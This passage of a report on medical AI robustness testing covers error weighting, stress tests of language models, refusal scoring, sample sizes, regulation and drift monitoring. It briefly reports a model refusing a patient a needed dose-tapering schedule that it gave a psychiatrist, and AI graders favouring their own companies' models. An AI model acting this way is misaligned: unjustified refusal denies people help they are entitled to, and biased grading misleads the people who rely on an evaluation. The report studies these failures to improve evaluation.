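Shared weights make it easier to compare published results. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, a ratio they chose because it kept the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking is useful for a public leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Their method for judging severity is more useful to a hospital. Three physicians rated each possible action in each case, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Gringras instead weights whole scenarios, from 1.0 where caution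 is the right response to 4.0 for emergencies.

Developers could publish the number of errors of each type and severity without combining them into one score. An emergency department and a screening service could then each apply their own weights to the same results. Gourabathina and colleagues report separate rates of harm and overburden in their triage study, which allows much the same weighting.

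### Two retinal models that swap places

Suppose a screening service tests two models on photographs from its replacement camera. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have disease that needs a referral. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with missed disease | 30 | 10 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 40 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 90% |
| Total if every error counts as 1 | 70 | 100 |
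| Total if missed disease counts as 20 | 640 | 290 |

Model A is better on average, but model B misses 20 fewer patients with disease and makes 50 more unnecessary referrals. Model B is therefore the better choice if one missed case is worse than 2.5 unnecessary referrals. Most eye specialists would probably agree that it is, so the service can choose between the models without agreeing on an exact weight for missed disease.

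The answer also depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had it and both models kept the same error rates, model A would miss three patients and make 44 unnecessary referrals, while model B would miss one and make 99. Model B would score better only if a missed disease counted for more than 27.5 unnecessary referrals, so with a weight of 20, model A would again score better. A test set that contains extra patients with disease can therefore lead the team to choose the wrong model unless they adjust the results for how common the disease is in the clinic.

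### A stress test of seven language models

In June 2026, Shen, Wu and Yu argued in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* that the safest model depends on the department. They named their method AI-MASLD, after a fatty liver disease, because routine blood tests can look normal even when the liver is badly damaged.

The test has 240 pairs of cases, 40 for each of six changes: irrelevant detail, everyday language, a patient's account that contradicts the findings, emotional language, events out of order, and different demographics. Clinicians wrote the cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers. The team ran the models in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer versions of the leading ones have since come out.

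The table gives the three main results. The extraction score is higher when a model picks out the right clinical facts concisely. The reversal rate is the share of correct judgements that became wrong under stress, averaged over the tests of everyday language and contradictions.

| Model | Extraction score | Reversal rate | Demographic consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.06 | 7.7% | 0.900 |
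| DeepSeek | 4.79 | 5.5% | 0.900 |
| GPT-5 | 4.60 | 16.2% | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.95 | 10.1% | 0.850 |
| Qwen-Int4 (compressed) | 1.47 | 3.9% | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 0.62 | 24.2% | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-8B with medical fine-tuning | 0.49 | 39.7% | 0.675 |

No model was best in every column. Shen and colleagues recommend GPT-5 for noisy emergency triage, Gemini 3 Pro for emotional psychiatric interviews, and DeepSeek for radiology cases with conflicting information.

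Their principle is sensible, but the numbers support it less well than the recommendations suggest. With irrelevant detail, GPT-5 scored 4.98 for extraction and DeepSeek scored 4.76, but with 40 cases that difference could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek also met the study's own thresholds for triage, conflicting information and demographic consistency, and missed the one for psychiatric interviews by 0.04, so a hospital could reasonably have used it almost everywhere. The evidence that GPT-5 had particular weaknesses is stronger. With emotional language, it scored 3.98, compared with 6.14 for Gemini 3 Pro.

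A reversal rate counts right answers that become wrong under stress, but leaves out wrong answers that become right. In the contradiction test, GPT-5 got 33 of the 40 original cases right. Under stress, nine of those became wrong, but five of the other seven became right, so its total fell only to 29. DeepSeek had two reversals and six recoveries, so its total rose from 34 to 38.

Shen and colleagues are right that a low reversal rate alone does not prove competence, but BioMistral-7B is a better example of this than Qwen-Int4, the model they use. They write that Qwen-Int4's low reversal rate conceals a collapse and that its judgements are "absent, not stable". Their results contradict this. On the contradiction test, Qwen-Int4 was right in 38 of the original cases and 37 of the altered ones. It did poorly on a different task, extracting clinical facts.

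There are also problems with the measures. The published formula for extraction is:

recall × purity / log₁₀(number of tokens + 1)

Recall is the share of the correct facts that the model found, purity is the share of the model's stated facts that were correct, and tokens are the word fragments in its answer. Recall and purity cannot exceed 1, so a 100-token answer could score at most about 0.5, but the reported scores go above 6. If the team left a constant multiplier out of the formula, the ranking would still hold.

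In its published example, the demographic test changes the symptoms as well as the demographics. One patient is a 45-year-old male engineer with crushing chest pain. The other is a 68-year-old female cleaner who complains first of itchy feet and then mentions a tight chest. A model that handled them differently might be reacting to the itchy feet rather than to age, sex or job.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians from one institution wrote all the cases, that 240 are too few for regulatory approval, and that nobody has checked the thresholds against patient outcomes.

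### Three kinds of pass mark

Shen and colleagues also propose fixed pass marks, including a reversal rate below 15%. GPT-5 failed with 16.2%, but they still recommended it for triage, with human oversight of cases that contain contradictions. One fewer reversal would have lowered its rate to 14.7%, which is a pass. A pass mark offers patients little protection if a single case can decide the result and the researchers who proposed it set it aside.

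Xian and colleagues note that no minimum safety standard exists for specific biomedical uses, so a hospital has to choose its own. It has three main options.

| Pass mark | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | Detect at least 85% of disease on every camera | Can fail a model on images that nobody could read |
| Maximum drop | Lose no more than five points | Passes a fall from 70% to 66% and fails one from 97% to 91% |
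| Clinicians' performance on the same altered cases | Miss no more disease than specialists do | Passes a poor model if the specialists also do badly |

When the pass mark is a maximum drop in accuracy, a model should not pass just because a test found no significant fall, since small tests often miss real ones. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, used a stricter rule after shuffling the answer options in 100 exam questions. The whole 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to lie within five points of zero. Three of four models met this rule, although Afrasyab added it after collecting the data.

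Comparing AI with clinicians is the fairest option when an alteration makes a case harder for everyone, but it is also the most expensive, and few studies have done it. Gourabathina and colleagues gave physicians both original and rewritten messages. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians answer cases from their benchmark, but only the unaltered versions. Many AI systems outscored even the physicians who had AI help, so requiring AI to match clinicians can set the standard too low as well as too high.

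A retinal service could combine the three. It could set a floor for detecting disease under each of its highest-priority shifts, and treat a drop of more than five points as a reason to investigate. If a model fell below the floor, specialists could read the same photographs to find out whether the images were the problem. The service should set these thresholds before anyone sees the results.

### How to count a refusal

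*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing exams, counts every refusal as wrong, even when the testers have removed an image and the model points out that it is missing. This rule may suit an exam, but a robustness test should reward the model for pointing out the missing image.

In another invented example, a retinal model receives 1,000 photographs, of which specialists consider 100 unreadable.

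| Invented example | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct diagnosis | 800 | 15 |
| Gives a wrong diagnosis | 60 | 5 |
| Declines | 40 | 80 |

The model scores 81.5% if the tester counts every refusal as wrong and 92.6% if the tester leaves refusals out. Under the second rule, the model could raise its score further by declining anything difficult. The best rule counts the 80 justified refusals as correct and the 15 lucky guesses as errors, which gives 88%. The tester should also report that the model declined 4.4% of readable photographs and answered 20% of unreadable ones, because the two mistakes have different consequences.

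*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) recommends risk–coverage curves, which show how the error rate among answered cases changes as a model answers a larger share of all cases. Refusals are useful only when the model declines cases it would have got wrong.

Unjustified refusals can also do harm. In one of Gringras's scenarios, a patient has ten days left of alprazolam, a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus warned the patient about the danger but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. It provided one when a psychiatrist made the same request. On a 0-to-4 scale of harm from omission, its answers averaged 2.0 for the patient and 0.2 for the psychiatrist.

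Technical failures need their own category. In Gringras's test, GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, almost always because it had reached a length limit. Counting those blanks as refusals made the model look less helpful to doctors than to patients, and leaving them out reversed the result.

The answer format also affects how often a model declines to answer. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used software to remove key details from medical exam questions. Adding an explicit option to decline made most models more uncertain, and it had a much larger effect than removing the details. Chatbot users rarely offer this option, so a test that includes it may overstate how often the model would decline in practice.

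AI graders can also be too generous when judging whether a reply is cautious enough. In a study published in July 2026, Afrasyab deleted the second half of patients' last messages and tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Four AI graders judged between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 responses to be suitably cautious, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%. The AI graders also tended to favour models from their own companies, enough to change which model looked safest. Clinicians should therefore grade at least a sample of the refusals.

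### How many cases a five-point drop requires

When testers run the same cases before and after a change, only those that switch between right and wrong help to show whether accuracy has changed, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a general formula for the number of pairs. For right-or-wrong answers, it becomes:

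*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the drop to detect (0.05 for a drop of five points) and *d* is the share of cases that switch in either direction. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

| Share of cases that switch | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 310 |
| 20% | About 620 |
| 33% | About 1,030 |

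The last row matches Kotawala's example, in which accuracy is 65% in one condition and 60% in the other. If each condition used different patients, the test would need about 1,470 per group. Kotawala warns that a common shortcut for adapting ordinary sample-size calculators to paired data gives 515 for this example, half the correct number.

A test with 300 pairs, like those in the example specifications for the pharmacy chatbot and MRI assistant, can barely detect a five-point drop if 10% of cases switch. If 20% switch, it can reliably detect only drops of about seven points or more. In Shen and colleagues' contradiction test, 14 of GPT-5's 40 cases switched, so the test could reliably detect only drops of about 24 points or more.

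If the test measures missed disease, only patients with the disease count towards the sample size. A service where one patient in ten has the disease would need about 3,100 unselected patients to find 310 with it, so it would do better to collect extra cases with the disease.

Several versions of one case also provide less information than the same number of separate cases. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, results for versions of the same case were correlated at 0.5 to 0.85, so its 1,000 variants provide about as much information about a model's average score as 116 to 182 unrelated cases.

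Showing that a drop is smaller than five points is a different task from detecting a drop. With 300 pairs and 10% of cases switching, a measured drop of two points would only just pass, because the true drop could plausibly be as large as five points, and a measured drop of three points would fail.

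## Who would adopt such tests, and how would they be kept up to date?

Regulators in the European Union, the United States and China want evidence that medical AI works outside the conditions it was developed in, but they mostly leave developers to choose which changes to test. A specialty's list of priorities could specify those changes if someone agreed to take responsibility for the list and keep it current.

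### Current rules and guidance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lives. It gives no figure for any clinical task and no list of changes to test. Harmonised standards, written by Europe's standards bodies, were supposed to provide some of that detail. A system that conforms to one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. But the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

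In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The National Law Review places medical devices among the products that EU safety law already covers, and for AI in those products the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The law firm COBALT gives the original date for this group as 2 August 2027, so the August 2026 date in many older papers was never right for most medical AI. Emergency patient triage may be an exception, because it is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, for which the duties start on 2 December 2027.

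The duties themselves could change too. The new regulation allows the European Commission to limit AI Act duties that duplicate equally protective product rules. Developers also need to track the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which concerns both the medical device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA recommends in the draft that test data generally come from sites not involved in development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also wants results broken down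 by patient group, site and equipment. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) adds that developers should check, where feasible, whether results are repeatable, possibly with simulated data or phantoms (objects that stand in for patients).

These recommendations would reveal some shifts, but testing at three hospitals could miss differences between scanners if all three use the same type. A breakdown by equipment must also separate machines from the same maker, because these gave different results in Kelly and colleagues' mammography study.

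The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI, which produces text or images. It describes the approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. Digital Health Insights describes the proposal as a two-part evaluation. The first part, the equivalent of a doctor's board exam, would cover clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and generalisability, and the second would confirm performance in the clinic. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA suggests matching the amount of evidence to a device's risk but does not specify how much it would expect at each level of risk.

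China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, issued its current guideline in 2022. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) turns it into a checklist. Developers have to provide performance results, which can include robustness and repeatability. If nobody can inspect how the model reaches its answers, they also have to analyse how factors such as equipment, scan settings and type of lesion affect the model. They need to provide a report on stress and adversarial tests only "if applicable".

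Liu and Yu applied the checklist to the public review summary of an approved breast ultrasound product. They found an analysis by factors including age, equipment, image resolution and type of hospital. They mention no stress test, though the manufacturer's full submission may contain one.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators coordinate their approaches, discusses stress tests more directly. Its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, describes them as a way to check a model's resilience to noise, outliers, varied inputs and adversarial attacks. Because the draft lists these together, a developer could test only adversarial attacks and appear to have dealt with robustness. IMDRF states that the document is neither regulation nor guidance.

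The guideline closest to a robustness specification is FUTURE-AI, which 117 experts from 50 countries published in 2025. The experts ask developers to list, at the design stage, the sources of data variation that could affect a tool in use, such as different equipment, technical faults and inconsistent labelling, and then to evaluate the tool against that list. But FUTURE-AI covers all of healthcare, so each specialty still has to decide which sources matter for a task, how severe they become in practice and how much lost performance is acceptable.

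### Who should own a test suite?

Five kinds of organisation could plausibly own a suite. The comparison below is a judgement, and individual organisations will differ.

| Owner | Expertise | Access to data | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialty society | Strong on clinical priorities, weaker on testing | Through members' hospitals, if they agree | High to start, then shared among many users | Members may be paid by developers or fear losing work to AI |
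| Regulator | Strong on evidence, spread thinly across specialties | Developers' submissions, often confidential | Falls on taxpayers or on developers' fees | Pressure to approve quickly, or to avoid blame |
| Hospital | Best on its own workflow | Best for its own patients and devices | High for one hospital | May have built or already bought the AI |
| Developer | Best on the model | Often large, but may lack a clinic's devices | Part of product development | Profits if the product passes |
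| Independent laboratory | Strong on testing, needs clinicians | Has to buy or borrow data | Needs steady funding | May depend on developers' fees |

Parts of such a system already exist, including the Ontario hospital group's chest X-ray set, the PathoROB benchmark in pathology and the thrombectomy taskforce's list of realistic features. None of the three combines a full set of priorities for a clinical task with private cases and regular updates.

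Dividing the work is probably best. A specialty society could decide which changes to test, and an independent laboratory could hold the private cases and run the tests. Developers would use a public set while building their products, and hospitals would check performance on their own equipment. The laboratory should not let developers choose which results it publishes, since they could then pay for several tests and show only the best result.

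Sharing also saves expert time. If two specialists each spend a minute labelling every photograph in a retinal suite of 6,000, the work takes 200 hours. If 50 hospitals each built their own suite, they would spend 10,000 hours. If they shared one and each labelled another 300 local photographs, the total would be 700 hours.

Responsibility is harder to divide because, as IMDRF notes, the manufacturer has the legal duty to monitor a device after sale but may depend on hospitals for most of the data. A purchase contract could therefore state who collects the data, who pays for it and who can switch the system off.

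A hospital that develops its own AI is both the manufacturer and the customer. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. He wants these systems regulated, but not as commercial devices. Under any such rules, it would be sensible for someone outside the hospital to hold at least some of the test cases.

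### Turning incidents into test cases

When a clinical AI misses a diagnosis, evaluators should add several test cases that share the cause. For example, if a retinal AI misses disease after an assistant stops using eye drops, they should confirm that the lack of drops caused the error. They should then collect photographs of other patients taken without drops, including some healthy patients, because the original photograph alone would tell them little. If the clinicians who wrote the specification had not listed skipped eye drops as a change to test, they should add it.

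New cases make scores from different years hard to compare. A model that scores 90% on one year's suite and 86% on the next may not have become worse, because the second suite may be harder. Evaluators can run the old model on both versions, or keep a fixed core of cases and report scores on it separately.

Cases that come from incidents also put the current product at a disadvantage, because evaluators found them through that product's failures, much as *Cancer-Myth* selected questions that particular models had got wrong. A competitor might score better on those cases but fail as often as the current product on others. Incident cases are useful for checking whether a developer has fixed a known problem, but a hospital choosing between products also needs cases selected without reference to either one.

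### Retesting when the model changes

In August 2025, the FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes the changes a developer intends to make to an AI device and how the developer will assess each one. A robustness specification would fit well in such a plan. For example, the developer of the MRI assistant could commit to repeating the motion test after every retraining and withholding the update if the system missed more findings.

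Keeping tests up to date is harder when a product depends on another company's model. IMDRF warns that a device's performance can degrade when a supplier changes the general-purpose model inside it. The FDA's discussion paper raises the same problem, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) lists periodic retesting against preset thresholds and clinician review of sampled outputs among its ideas for monitoring. A blog post by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, describes an earlier request to the FDA about whether nightly retesting would detect unannounced changes to a cloud supplier's model.

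Nightly tests are practical only if software can score them. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), Garcia, Sidulova and colleagues, one of them at the FDA, compare three ways to evaluate generative AI: benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by other models. They describe the choice as a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale. A hospital could run a short automatic test every night and ask clinicians to grade answers after a major update or an unexpected result.

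Testing a model update may take fewer cases than testing a new camera, because two versions of a model often give the same answers. If 5% of cases switch between right and wrong, the formula for paired cases gives about 150 pairs to detect a five-point drop in accuracy, half as many as if 10% switch. With a language model, the tester should first run the old version twice to see how many answers change without an update.

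### Keeping some cases private

Developers need public examples to understand what a test suite requires, but a model trained on the test cases can pass without being robust. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper includes a section on this problem, known as benchmark contamination.

Keeping the cases private doesn't fully protect the test. If a laboratory sends private cases to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, even without the answers. The laboratory needs an agreement that the developer will not keep them, or it can run the model on its own computers. Detailed scores can also leak information, because a developer who submits 50 slightly different versions of a model can keep whichever one happens to score best. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce this risk.

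The laboratory could replace a fifth of the private cases each year and publish the retired ones. Developers would then learn from real examples, and most of the suite would remain unseen.

### The local acceptance test

A good result on a shared test suite doesn't show that a product will work in a particular hospital, as the differences between sites using Epic's sepsis model suggest. IMDRF suggests that past data from the site, together with control data, may be enough to check a simple installation. More complex workflows may need a trial period under human supervision.

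A retinal service could start with a few hundred recent photographs from its own cameras, including extra cases with disease, and check that the software reads every file correctly. It could then run the AI in silent mode, where it processes new patients' photographs but clinicians don't see the results. This can reveal failures that testing on stored photographs would miss, such as images that never reach the AI. The service should repeat the relevant parts of the test whenever it changes a camera, its record software or its referral rules.

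### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual change in a model's inputs or performance after installation. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes the agency's request for ways to detect drift in both inputs and outputs. Hospitals can track both immediately, whereas the correct diagnosis may take months to arrive, but outputs can look normal while patients come to harm.

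Suppose an AI screens 1,000 people a week, of whom 100 have disease. It refers 90 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 healthy people, or 135 in all. The weekly total will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11, so the service sets an alarm for totals more than three standard deviations from 135. If the AI later detects only 80 of the 100, missed patients double from 10 to 20 a week, but average referrals fall only to 125, which would set off the alarm in about one week in 60.

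Specialists would notice the change sooner if they reread some of the photographs that the AI had cleared. If they reread 200 a week, they would find about 23 missed cases in ten weeks at the original rate and about 46 at the new one, assuming they recognised every case. Rereading takes more work than counting referrals, but it measures missed cases, which are the most important error.

An alarm doesn't show why performance appears to have declined. For the US Veterans Health Administration's algorithm, much of the apparent decline came from a fall in how often patients were admitted or died. For language models, IMDRF adds that monitoring has to distinguish drift from ordinary variation between answers. Rerunning the fixed suite helps with both problems. A lower score on the old cases probably means that the model or its software has changed. If the score hasn't dropped, evaluators should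 look for changes in the patients, equipment or clinical practice.

### The case against a compulsory suite

Cost is the most common objection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's requirements for high-risk systems are already excessive and that postponing them only delayed the problem. Large companies can afford a compulsory test suite more easily than small ones, so requiring one could also reduce competition.

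A shared suite would lower the cost for each company, and regulators could require fewer tests for low-risk tasks. However, the FDA's paper shows that endorsing that principle is easier than setting the levels. The agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

A compulsory suite could also give false assurance. MedTech Dive notes that the possible inputs and outputs of generative AI may be too numerous to test. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises the related problem of sample size. A hospital that sees a certificate might skip its own checks, leaving patients less safe than if no certificate existed. A certificate would be less misleading if it stated the model version, the date, the conditions tested and the largest error rate still compatible with the results. It should also expire when the model changes, though neither measure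 would help a hospital that checks only whether the model passed.

Developers would have a strong incentive to train for the test. Di Salvo and colleagues' training experiment showed how much this can inflate a score. Some of this training is desirable, since a model that has learned to handle motion in the scanner is better for patients who move. But it does harm when developers neglect whatever the suite omits. Private cases and yearly additions reduce that risk, but only monitoring in the clinic can reveal what the suite has missed.

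A legal requirement can go out of date or never take effect. Europe tied its duties for high-risk AI to standards that arrived late, and then postponed the duties. Lawmakers could avoid part of this problem by requiring developers to publish results on a specialty's current list, without writing the list itself into law. Regulators could later add pass marks for dangerous tasks where the evidence is good enough to set them. The weakness is that specialty societies would have to keep funding and revising their lists, or developers would end up testing for outdated scanners.
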